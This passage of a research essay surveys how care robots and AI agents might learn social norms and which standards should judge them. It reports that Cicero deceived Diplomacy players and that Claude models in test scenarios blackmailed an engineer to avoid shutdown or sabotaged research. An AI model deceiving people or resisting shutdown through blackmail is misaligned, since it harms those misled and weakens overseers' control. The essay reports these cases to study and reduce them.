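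The less willing people are to object, the less their silence should count. In the Norwegian nursing homes, where staff protected one another, the robot should expect few objections. If people there objected to one crossing in twenty, a silent crossing would lower the robot's belief to 0.16, almost the same as if it had ignored reactions.

A robot can learn several things from one spoken reprimand. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and is told not to, because the mug is Casey's. The robot can learn who owns the mug, that it may not pick up this mug, and that ownership is the reason.

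Their system stores these separately. When a person forbids an action on some object, the system looks for a rule that covers this case and as few permitted cases as possible. When a person permits something that a rule forbids, the system narrows the rule. It can also use a rule it already has to infer facts about an object. If it has a rule against throwing away people's belongings, and someone stops it from throwing away a block, it infers that the block probably belongs to somebody.

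The researchers tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three owners. When it was told who owned each block and given a verdict on every one, its rules predicted 99.5% of the permissions correctly. With verdicts on a quarter of the blocks, they predicted 78.7%, compared with 58.3% for assuming that everything is allowed. With so few verdicts, the rules often differed considerably from the real ones, even where they gave the right answers. When the system had to clear the blocks away and was corrected after each mistake, it made about six mistakes, compared with 15 if it had assumed that everything was allowed.

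In a demonstration with a real robot, one user stopped the robot from throwing away a red block by claiming to own it, and the robot left that user's other red blocks alone too. It then refused a second user's request to throw away one of the first user's objects, but complied when the second user claimed to own that object. The system accepts ownership claims as true, so a user could have had everything on the table thrown away by lying.

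### Separating "rude" from "useless"

A nurse who frowns at a robot may mean that its action was unacceptable, or only that it was unhelpful. Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2018), in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, present STAR (Socially Training Agents via Reinforcement), a framework that gives people a separate feedback channel for each complaint.

The system learns two models from this feedback. One predicts an action's effectiveness as a number, and the other predicts whether the action is permissible. The system checks actions against the second model in order of predicted effectiveness, starting with the highest, and takes the first one that passes. It therefore rejects any action it predicts is impermissible, however effective, whereas a single combined reward would allow effectiveness to outweigh impermissibility.

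Alkoby and colleagues tested STAR in a version of Tetris where two agents take turns placing coloured blocks. Each agent likes some colours to touch and dislikes others. Under one social code, a move was unacceptable if it lowered the agents' combined satisfaction. Under a stricter code, it was unacceptable if it harmed the other agent at all. The researchers compared four kinds of feedback over ten games: effectiveness only, acceptability only, both in separate channels, and both combined into one signal.

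With the blended signal, the agents cleared many rows and often broke the code, much as if nobody had complained about their manners. With separate channels, they learned both to clear rows and to follow the code, and in the last three games they cleared almost as many rows as the code allowed. A care robot with a single thumbs-down button would receive a blended signal.

The feedback came from a program that imitated a person's judgements, so it was more consistent than a tired colleague's would be. STAR also assumes that the team agrees about its norms and that some acceptable action is always available. The agent learns whatever norms staff teach it, so if they mark hurrying a resident as acceptable, it will hurry residents. Alkoby and colleagues exclude actions that could do real harm, which they think should be forbidden outright.

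### When every sanction is public

A single robot sees only a small share of the sanctions on its ward. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) examines what agents can learn if they can all see every sanction, as if every honk of a driver's horn were recorded in a shared database.

In the games, agents punish each other with a beam that freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes the target for a while and deducts 10 points from its reward. Whenever an agent has another one in range, firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval. Each agent trains a classifier on all these events to predict from the scene whether the group would disapprove. The agent gets a small bonus for firing when the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for firing when it doesn't. It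 learns to comply because getting hit reduces its reward.

In one game, the agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if they agree on one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half prefer green. Agents with the classifier turned more than half the field a single colour on average, and they earned more than agents without it. They didn't fire more often, so the gain came from their choice of targets.

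But the classifier also amplified whatever pattern of punishment happened to appear early. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, and punished those who planted anything else. The section on standards discusses how human groups can enforce harmful norms as well as pointless ones.

Two details of the experiment would cause trouble in a care home:

- Agents also fired to drive rivals away from food, and the classifier counted this as disapproval. A nurse who snaps at a colleague because she is tired would have the same effect.
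- The researchers had to stop training the classifier partway through. When they let it continue in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose and then fell again. They suspect that once punishment had suppressed a behaviour, the classifier saw no more examples and forgot that the behaviour was wrong. But a classifier that has stopped learning can't follow a change in the norm.

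In the pollution game, agents that learned only from the sanctions they witnessed did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents with access to all sanctions.

### Fifty rules that no model could know

For NormGym, published in November 2026, Li and colleagues made all 50 norms arbitrary "silly rules", so that language models could not know them in advance. One norm forbids leaving by the left door, and another allows movement only on even-numbered turns. Others require a zigzag queue or seating by shirt colour.

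The newcomer enters a simulated café with several other agents and has errands to do, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A red X appears on any agent that breaks the hidden norm. At least one of the others doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer can see violations. It has 200 steps to learn the norm, and at each step it writes down its current guess.

The researchers then hold that belief fixed and test it in the same café with new starting positions and in an unfamiliar layout such as a bank or a library. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success means finishing both errands without breaking the norm.

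| Newcomer | Familiar layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller models scored 4% at most. For the human figure, Li and colleagues kept the best result on each norm rather than an average. Fifty people played two norms each, drawn from 25 of the 50, so about four people tried each one. The figure shows that people can solve these tests, but not how well a typical person does. Newer models may do better than the ones in the table.

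The errands themselves were easy for the best model, Opus 5, which completed 95.7% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm. So if staff can put a rule into words, they should probably tell the robot directly.

### Learning only from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues had a language model score how closely each written belief matched the real norm. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after the newcomer saw others comply. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, though violations continued after that. People reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

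In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this belief after seeing other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, and dropped it only when one of its own moves drew a penalty. Even if the community had penalised only one violation in ten, those 173 unpunished moves should have cut the odds that the norm existed by a factor of about 80 million.

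A care robot with this weakness would have to offend residents before it could learn what offends them. It would also fail to learn from its most plentiful evidence, which is colleagues following the rules.

Training helped only a little. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best version was trained both to choose permissible moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Its joint success rose from 0% to 13.7%. Its score on the judging exercise alone rose from 53.4% to 83.6%, but in the full test its beliefs still barely changed after it saw what happened to other agents. A larger model might benefit more.

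Li and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement learning networks from scratch, one for each norm, with a million steps of practice. These reached 8.0% or 12.7% in the familiar layout, depending on the design. A penalty large enough to deter violations can also deter work. The networks lost 20 points for a violation and earned 10 for a finished errand, and many learned to avoid violations by standing still. They waited on about 55% of steps and did nothing else in about a fifth of the test episodes.

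### A debate with a hidden entry rule

In NormGym, the red X shows exactly which move broke the norm. Wynn and colleagues used a less informative sanction in their October 2026 study. A small language model, Gemma-3 4B, joins two others in answering 50 difficult exam questions. It gets more answers right when the others share their reasoning, but they share it only if its message satisfies a hidden norm. Otherwise it receives the words "No response."

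The 48 norms are as arbitrary as those in NormGym. A message may have to include a lightning-bolt emoji, stay under 30 words, or use the invented word "drendal" instead of "and". The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the debates go on.

Both studies simulated the other community members. In NormGym, they were scripted route planners, and the software gave out the red marks. In the debating community, they were copies of GPT-5-nano. The people in NormGym only played newcomers. Neither study shows how well a model would learn from human colleagues, who forget their own rules and overlook violations.

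A newcomer that remembered only its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. The researchers therefore tried four versions of the normative module, which edits the newcomer's drafts.

| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the draft to resemble the members' past messages, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down a rule based on the members' messages, then edits the draft to fit it |
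| Contrastive | Also looks at the newcomer's rejected messages, and infers the rule from the differences |
| Theory of Mind | Records its own belief and its guess at what each member believes, then combines them into a rule |

Direct Edit did best on average, with 61% of messages following the norm. Infer + Edit depended heavily on its language model, reaching 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If the rule it writes is wrong, every later edit is wrong too. In a separate trial on six norms with Qwen3 8B, Theory of Mind reached 20%, compared with 2% for Infer + Edit. The Contrastive module was erratic; with Qwen3 8B, it followed a norm requiring a star symbol 79% of the time but never followed one requiring a star emoji.

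Compliance also depended on the kind of norm. Newcomers followed the norm 61% of the time when they only had to insert something, such as a symbol or a set phrase, but 17% of the time when they had to use a word an exact number of times. Some of these failures are probably counting errors, since a model can infer that it should write "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Other failures are harder to explain. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but began them with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when that was the required word.

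### Copying the habits along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, such as adding a star or using the word "side". Copying such incidental behaviour along with the norm is called over-imitation. The newcomers that followed the norm most often also copied the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm.

In one case, the real norm was to include a lightning bolt, but a Theory of Mind module wrote that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, "side" and the invented word "velmish". It also supplied purposes for them, with lightning bolts marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which use sanctions, still copied, though somewhat less than Infer + Edit.

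This alone doesn't show bad judgement. Adding a star has no drawback, while an excluded newcomer loses its colleagues' help, so even a small suspicion that the star is compulsory is a good reason to include it. The researchers therefore gave copying a drawback. They limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave members habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or laying out twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that knew which behaviour the group enforced would have left out the sonnet.

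Instead, norm-following and correct answers both fell steeply for nearly every combination of model and module. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the best model. The combinations that had copied most before showed the largest drop, so Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models were still copying. That is the most likely explanation, although sonnets and long lists may also have made a single emoji harder to spot.

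Children over-imitate too, often because they take an adult's odd action for a social rule, but they do so selectively. Wynn and colleagues cite an experiment by Stefanie Keupp and her co-authors in which preschoolers copied pointless actions less when copying had a material cost. The models in the debates apparently made no such adjustment, although their task was quite different from the children's.

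NormGym reports better results, at least for one strong model. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six. It did worse on the two norms about forbidden doors, in one case because it mistook the pauses for a rule about queueing and right of way. A stronger model and a clearer sanction probably both helped.

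Even so, 43% of the separate rules in Opus 5's final beliefs were spurious, such as keeping clear of doorways. Oldenburg and Tan's learner, which contains no language model, also inferred spurious rules. An extra rule about doorways does little damage in a café, but the incidental habits on a ward include pet names and false entries in the records. A robot that can't tell these habits from real norms, such as queuing for snacks, will learn them too.

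Wynn and colleagues suggest building systems that test whether a message would still have drawn a sanction without a particular behaviour. A newcomer could do this by sending a message with the lightning bolt but without the star, at the risk of getting no reply. In a care home, a similar experiment might mean walking in on a resident without knocking, so the robot should ask a nurse instead.

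## The standards that mark behaviour as undesirable

A care robot that could tell norms from habits, and work out exactly which behaviour its ward enforces, could still learn harmful norms. In the Norwegian nursing homes, it would keep quiet about neglect even more reliably than a robot that learned norms less accurately. One of NormGym's arbitrary rules seats people by shirt colour. Seating residents by skin colour would be segregation, but the learning problem would be the same.

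A model can do well on a test of norm competence without showing that it would reject a bad norm. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) questioned five models about norms in 30 short stories and 30 comic strips. The two best models answered more than 96% of the questions about the written stories correctly. But the norms were knocking before entering, not littering, queueing, being punctual and offering a seat to the elderly. People would want a robot to follow all of these, so the test included no norm that a model should reject.

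### Fines that made everyone poorer

People do enforce rules that hurt their own group. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues had 232 students play a game in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 30 units of money and could put up to 20 of them into a common pot. In the harmful version of the game, each unit in the pot paid 0.2 units to every player. A player who contributed one unit therefore lost 0.8 units, while the other three gained 0.6 between them. This left the group 0.2 units poorer, so the group did best if nobody contributed.

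In some groups, players could also fine each other. A fine cost the person who imposed it 1 unit and took 3 from the target. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round without fines and 3.4 with them. They mostly fined people who gave less than the others. Players in the groups with fines earned 10.8 units less over the game. The extra contributions alone account for that difference (2.7 × 0.2 × 20), so the figure apparently leaves out the fines, each of which destroyed another four units.

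The researchers then asked 115 other people to rate how socially appropriate each contribution was, and paid them for matching the most common answer. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. Among raters who saw records of real games with fines, those who saw more fines condemned contributing nothing more strongly. A robot that learned from sanctions would probably also conclude that contributing nothing is inappropriate.

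The players said they fined others mostly for fairness and to raise contributions, and hardly ever for revenge. Contributing looks like generosity, and Abbink and colleagues think people applied a familiar norm without checking its consequences. The loss of 10.8 units was small compared with the 600 each player received. The experiment can't show how often real workplaces enforce harmful rules, but it does show that enforcement is poor evidence that a rule does any good. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites an older theoretical result that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour.

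Learning from approval instead of punishment has the same problem. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020) found in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* that wasteful contributions in a similar game also rose when players could reward each other.

### Learning selfishness as readily as generosity

In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) built an assistant whose only fixed principle was to learn a group's norms and match them. They tested it in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The players were copies of GPT-4 with a one-line policy such as "be selfish when making offers". The assistant, also GPT-4, watched them play and rewrote its own policy after each of five training rounds.

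The assistant adopted selfish principles as readily as generous ones. Selfish players offered nothing and altruistic players offered everything, and in both cases the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after a single rewrite, even though GPT-4 tends to propose fair splits by default. When 80% of a group was selfish, about 80% of the 20 runs produced a selfish assistant.

One result is less reassuring than it first looks. An assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars became much more generous when it had to divide grams of medicine. That generosity came from an altruistic prior, a starting assumption that Fränken and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily, and not from anything the assistant saw the group do.

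This result was largely predictable, because the simulated players were always consistent and the researchers designed the method to follow the group. It shows what a pure norm learner does when nobody gives it a standard.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Suppose staff on one ward object whenever somebody enters a bedroom without knocking, while staff on another object whenever somebody seats a Roma resident by the window. Suppose too that the two wards' records of compliance and objections match event for event, including the tone of the objections. A filter based only on who complied and who objected would have to keep both rules or drop both. Telling them apart requires a premise about what a rule may do to people, which the records don't contain.

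Real records may also show the resident protesting, her family complaining, or other wards seating people differently. A system that learned from this behaviour too would probably make fewer mistakes. But a developer would still have to decide that the resident's protest outweighs the staff's agreement, and more recordings wouldn't settle that.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, describe the mistake as confusing "is" with "ought". They rely on the principle that purely descriptive premises can't validly support a conclusion about what someone should do. "Staff here call residents 'sweetie'" is descriptive, so "the robot should call residents 'sweetie'" doesn't follow from it. One of their examples is Tay, because people posting racist remarks was no reason for Tay to post them. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) had already distinguished "mimetic" from "anchored"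 alignment in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*.

Kim and colleagues accept that the argument becomes valid if we add the premise that machines ought to have our values, but that premise is itself an "ought" and needs a defence. Learning only from unbiased people doesn't solve the problem either. People often act against their own moral beliefs without noticing, for example by favouring their own group, and professional ethicists show similar biases. A developer would also need a standard to pick out the unbiased people.

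In the system they propose, the ethical principles have to come from the designers, and the robot learns only facts. The robot's rules have the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". From each principle, the designers derive a factual statement that must be true for the rule to be acceptable. Suppose the rule is to enter bedrooms without knocking, and the principle is that people decide who comes into their own rooms. The robot then has to check whether the residents accept unannounced visits, which it can learn from their reactions.

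Developers can reply that they treat behaviour as evidence of values, as a doctor treats wincing as evidence of pain, and don't deduce values from it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes this view of preferences, treating them as informative about people's values but the wrong thing to aim at. This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide which behaviour is good evidence.

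Principles also need to be justified. Kim and colleagues use principles of generalisation, autonomy and utility, but don't defend that choice in the paper. Philosophers who do defend such principles usually test them against moral intuitions, which Kim and colleagues consider prone to bias. The is-ought objection is therefore a good argument against a system that only copies, but it doesn't settle which standard a developer should use.

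### Four sources of a standard

A developer could judge behaviour by its outcomes for everyone affected. *Aligned with Whom* (2022) uses a benchmark of this kind from welfare economics, which counts effects on people other than the system's operator. By this standard, contributing in Abbink's game was wrong even though players approved of it, and so is silence about neglect, because residents bear the cost. It can also cover harms too new for any norm. The main objection is that someone has to add the outcomes up:

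U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here Uᵢ is how well person i fares and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. On a ward, this would put a resident's embarrassment at being hurried and a nurse's missed break on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such a scale exists in general, although they accept that some comparisons are clear, such as one person's severe illness against another's inconvenience at wearing a mask.

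An AI teammate can observe the group's existing sanctions, which reflect local knowledge that no developer has. If people on the ward care who sits in which armchair, a newcomer has a good enough reason to respect that. But groups also punish people to uphold harmful norms, as Abbink and colleagues showed. Norms that depend on sanctions will also probably protect the people who are able to punish, and not everyone is. A resident with advanced dementia, for example, can do little to a nurse who ignores her.

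Outside principles stay the same from ward to ward. They include law, professional codes and a written constitution, meaning a document that describes how an AI system should behave. People can read and criticise them before the robot starts work. The main objection is that they may reflect their writers' biases, as Fränken and colleagues warn. They are also hard to apply to unexpected requests, and a principle such as "treat residents with dignity" doesn't settle whether to call Mrs Berg by her first name.

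Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer that the system follow standards that the people affected have negotiated, or that none of them could reasonably reject. They don't need a common scale of value, since people with very different ideas of a good life can still agree that a robot should knock. This approach also gives residents a say, which they don't have when the standards come from the group's sanctions.

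People may not agree on these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system can follow what people would have agreed to, that people can use separate systems where the effects on others are small, and that a few norms are easier to agree on than a ranking of all outcomes. Separate systems are little help on a hospital ward that shares one robot. Hypothetical agreement is more promising, but its fairness depends on who decides what people would have agreed to, and a developer in a hurry may assume that everyone shares her views.

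The four sources can disagree about the same act, such as the staff's lie to a widow with dementia that her husband was at the cottage. The lie may well be right if judged by its outcomes, and her carers apparently impose no sanctions for it, but some professional codes forbid it. Agreement would depend on what she would have wanted, which staff could perhaps have asked her earlier in her illness. A developer who filters out all deception sides with those codes, perhaps without noticing.

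### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues narrow the problem by asking what a system's role requires. A robot that does one job needs standards for that job rather than a complete theory of value. They argue that developers already train models this way but describe it as following preferences. Raters comparing two chatbot answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would enjoy more.

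The suggested standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, avoids manipulation and refuses to harm others on the person's behalf. A similar ideal of a good carer would rule out yelling, even on a ward where everyone yells.

Many researchers and developers haven't distinguished people's values from their preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, wrote in July 2026 that most widely deployed systems still rest on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values.

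However, roles can contain the prejudice a developer wants to keep out. Many offices once expected a good secretary to be a woman and to make the coffee. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many norms are oppressive. They want society to negotiate the standards for each role, so whether those standards are fair depends on who takes part. Anagnou and Salge add that researchers have no agreed framework for studying the norms that language models develop among themselves. Several robots on a ward could therefore develop norms that nobody negotiated.

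### Testing for prejudice

To test for prejudice, a developer can keep the situation the same, change only the group a person belongs to, and compare the robot's actions:

D = |P(a | s, g₁) − P(a | s, g₂)|

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and g₁ and g₂ are the two groups. If the robot answers a bell at once with probability 0.9 for a Norwegian resident and 0.7 for a Pakistani resident, D is 0.2.

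Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, ran this kind of test on language models that choose a robot's actions. The model receives a task description and a list of options, and the robot takes the option the model gives the highest probability. The researchers described 16 tasks, such as deciding how far to stand from someone, whom to rescue first, or whom to ask to serve coffee at a meeting. They then varied only the person's gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age. When a task involved choosing between two people, they averaged the results over both orders of mention, because a model may favour whoever is mentioned first.

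The models gave discriminatory answers, such as labelling "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. Some of this may be a reaction to the words, since "gypsy" often appears in hostile text. The researchers also included "Romani", and comparing the answers for the two terms can help separate a reaction to the word from prejudice against the people.

A robot can treat every group equally and still behave badly. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a robot that chose among pictures of people's faces using CLIP, a model that matches pictures to words. According to Georgia Tech, the robot was less likely to pick women than men when it looked for the "doctor". It also obeyed commands to put "the criminal" in a box. A robot that picked faces of every group equally often as criminals would pass a test that compares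 groups, but Hundt said a well-designed system would refuse the command. Hundt and colleagues concluded that correcting disparities isn't enough, and recommended pausing or reworking such methods until developers can show that the methods are safe and just.

Unequal treatment can be right. A robot should face a deaf resident when it speaks, and it may need to help a wheelchair user first in an evacuation. The test detects differences in treatment, but the developer needs a standard to judge whether they are justified. The test can also miss prejudice triggered by clues such as an accent or a surname, unless the developer varies those too.

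### Testing for aggression

For aggression, a developer can measure the cost that an action imposes on the partner:

cost(a) = V(a₀) − V(a)

V is how well the partner can expect to fare, and a₀ is the gentlest action that would still work. Yelling at a resident who won't get dressed has a cost, because waiting and trying again would probably have worked. Gripping a resident's arm as she falls may bruise her, but the cost by this measure is zero if nothing gentler would stop the fall.

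The fines in Abbink's game are a simple case because each one takes exactly 3 units from its target, whether it was imposed out of fairness or spite. This is a good reason to measure the target's loss rather than the punisher's motive. However, the size of the loss does not show whether a fine was justified. A fine that protects a useful norm may be worth the loss, depending on the standard used to judge it.

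Measuring V is much harder outside a game, where there are no points to count. Developers would need signs that a resident was frightened, such as crying, pulling away or refusing care the next day. Social value orientation, which was calculated from players' speeds in the crossing experiment, is an equally indirect measure. The test also has to count what the robot fails to do, because ignoring someone's bell can hurt as much as shouting. If the developer counts only the nurses as partners, yelling at residents will appear harmless.

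### Testing for deception

A developer can test a system for deception by comparing its statements with its plans or the information it has. If a care robot records that it checked on a resident at ten o'clock, an auditor can look at its movement log. Promises are harder to test because the auditor needs access to the robot's plans.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes Cicero, a Meta agent whose plans its developers could read. Diplomacy players negotiate in private and then all reveal their moves at once, so they have many opportunities to lie.

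Cicero's planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, then chose its own move. For each message, the system formed an "intent" made up of the moves it planned for itself and the moves it was seeking from the recipient. A language model then wrote the message to fit this intent. The developers had trained that model on messages from about 40,000 online games between people, after labelling the messages with the moves they seemed to imply.

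Several filters then checked each draft. Some removed nonsense and contradictions, and another removed messages that didn't fit the intent. A further filter blocked messages that it estimated would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as one that revealed a planned attack. This last filter served Cicero's interests rather than honesty, so Cicero could chat pleasantly with a player it planned to attack without mentioning the attack.

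Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. It scored more than twice their average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Meta presented it as largely honest.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024), after going through Cicero's messages. In one game, Cicero played France and arranged with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea, and told Germany that England trusted it. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and later told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

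Cicero's design probably explains both cases. The intent covered only moves, so nothing tied other statements to the truth, and the language model had learned its small talk from people who had girlfriends. The planner also recalculated as the game went on, so Cicero could make a promise that matched its plan at the time and break that promise later. The intent was also specific to one recipient, so checking each message separately could miss a scheme that involved two conversations.

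Park and colleagues call the England case premeditated. That's debatable, since no part of Cicero was designed to deceive, but England was misled either way. A stricter test would record every promise the system makes and flag any later plan that breaks one without warning the person who relied on it. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model may respond to sanctions by apologising and promising to change while it goes on acting as before, so researchers should measure what it does.

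### Putting a standard into training

An early method, described by Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used a separate model to classify descriptions of behaviour as acceptable or not. The model had learned this from *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic about a rude boy and a polite one. Agents in three text-based worlds received one reward for their task and another for behaviour that the classifier accepted. They still did their tasks, and people judged their behaviour more acceptable. But the classifier's standard came from one comic, and the agents learned which actions it accepted without learning why.

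In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons make a difference. They started with fictional scenarios in which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes behaved badly. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to stop him from shutting it down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option after different kinds of extra training. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

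| Extra training | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these cases | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the examples in the second row had little effect, even though every example showed a model refusing to do something very similar to the misbehaviour possible in the test. For the third row, the researchers gave a model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote the answers, then deleted those instructions before training. The resulting answers discussed the model's values as well as passing up the chance to misbehave.

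The advice data looked least like the test, because the person had the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. It worked as well as 28 times as much data on cases like the test, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

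The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The added instructions also told the model to be transparent and to leave final decisions to people, so the answers probably differed in what they recommended as well as in how they explained it. The advice format wasn't enough on its own. Claude had rewritten each answer in that data to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, close to the starting rate.

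Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The best version cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't fully understand why these methods work, and they stress that their tests cover only some of the ways a model could go wrong.

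For a care robot, this suggests training on conversations in which a nurse asks whether she may record a missed check as done, and the system explains why a false entry could hurt the resident. Nobody knows yet whether such training would carry over to a robot's own record-keeping. The training would also teach whatever standard the developer wrote down. If a constitution required carers to protect colleagues at all costs, well-reasoned advice based on it would presumably teach that rule just as efficiently.

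## Learning from good and bad demonstrations together

Once a developer has a standard, the simplest way to use it is to have people sort recordings into good and bad, then delete the bad ones. Tesla did this with driving, according to *Cars that learn from humans*, an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk. By early 2023 the company had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars for a new driving system. Workers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do". The system learned only from drivers who had handled a situation well.

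Deleting the bad recordings also throws away information. In the pedestrian and vehicle study, the agent trained only on the best games did worse than agents also trained on failures. A care robot trained only on calm shifts never sees yelling, but it also never sees thousands of harmless things, so it has no evidence that yelling is wrong.

A developer can instead keep some bad recordings, label them as bad, and train the policy to act less like them. Most of a bad shift is ordinary work that good shifts also contain, such as opening the curtains, so comparing the two can identify what made the bad shift bad.

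### From ignoring bad examples to avoiding them

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, start with a few expert demonstrations and a large pool of mixed quality. They train a discriminator, a classifier that tells two sources of data apart, to give expert steps a score D near 1 and other steps a score near 0. Since the pool contains some expert behaviour too, the discriminator's loss has a correction, which *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) writes out in full:

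η · E_expert[−log D] + E_pool[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_expert[−log(1 − D)]

E is an average over the expert data or the pool, and η is the assumed share of expert behaviour in the pool. The middle term would penalise that share, and the last term cancels the penalty. The discriminator also takes the policy's probability for each action as an input, and the discriminator's outputs become weights in the cloning loss. A step with a low weight has little influence on the policy, but the method does not train the policy to avoid that step.

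*SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) labels the bad demonstrations instead of the good ones. It treats the unlabelled pool as a mixture of good and bad behaviour and subtracts the bad part: d_good = (d_pool − b · d_bad) / (1 − b). Here d is how often each action occurs in each situation, and b is the unknown share of bad behaviour in the pool. SafeDICE estimates b as the smallest ratio d_pool/d_bad for any action, which is the largest value that leaves no frequency negative. Suppose that when residents resist dressing, staff yell at 10% of them in the pool and 40% in the bad recordings. If no other action has a lower ratio, b is 0.25, and subtracting a quarter of 40% removes the yelling completely. The estimate of b is accurate only if bad carers often do something that good carers almost never do.

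Another idea is to make the policy as different as possible from the bad demonstrations. Jang and colleagues warn that this is unstable with the KL divergence, which has no upper limit, so training can push it towards infinity. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) makes the idea workable by learning a reward function that gives bad demonstrations low scores, together with a policy that earns high ones. A further term keeps the rewards from growing without limit. Because bad recordings are scarce, UNIQ reweights the pool to resemble them. It then clones the pool, giving more weight to actions with a higher expected reward. In one simulated task, where a small robot has to press buttons while avoiding hazards, UNIQ had a safety cost of 12.2, compared with 66.5 for SafeDICE. However, its task score was only 8.8, compared with 23.0, because avoiding what the bad demonstrators did also meant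 avoiding most of the ways to score.

In a separate test, UNIQ had a lower safety cost than a clone trained only on safe runs. This suggests bad examples can contain information that good ones lack. *SafeMIL* (2025) and *OSIL* (2026) also learn from a few bad runs and a large pool of other runs.

### ContraDICE

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, use good and bad examples together. Their method, ContraDICE, takes a small good set, a small bad set and a large unlabelled set. It looks for a policy that minimises

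KL(d ‖ d_good) − α · KL(d ‖ d_bad)

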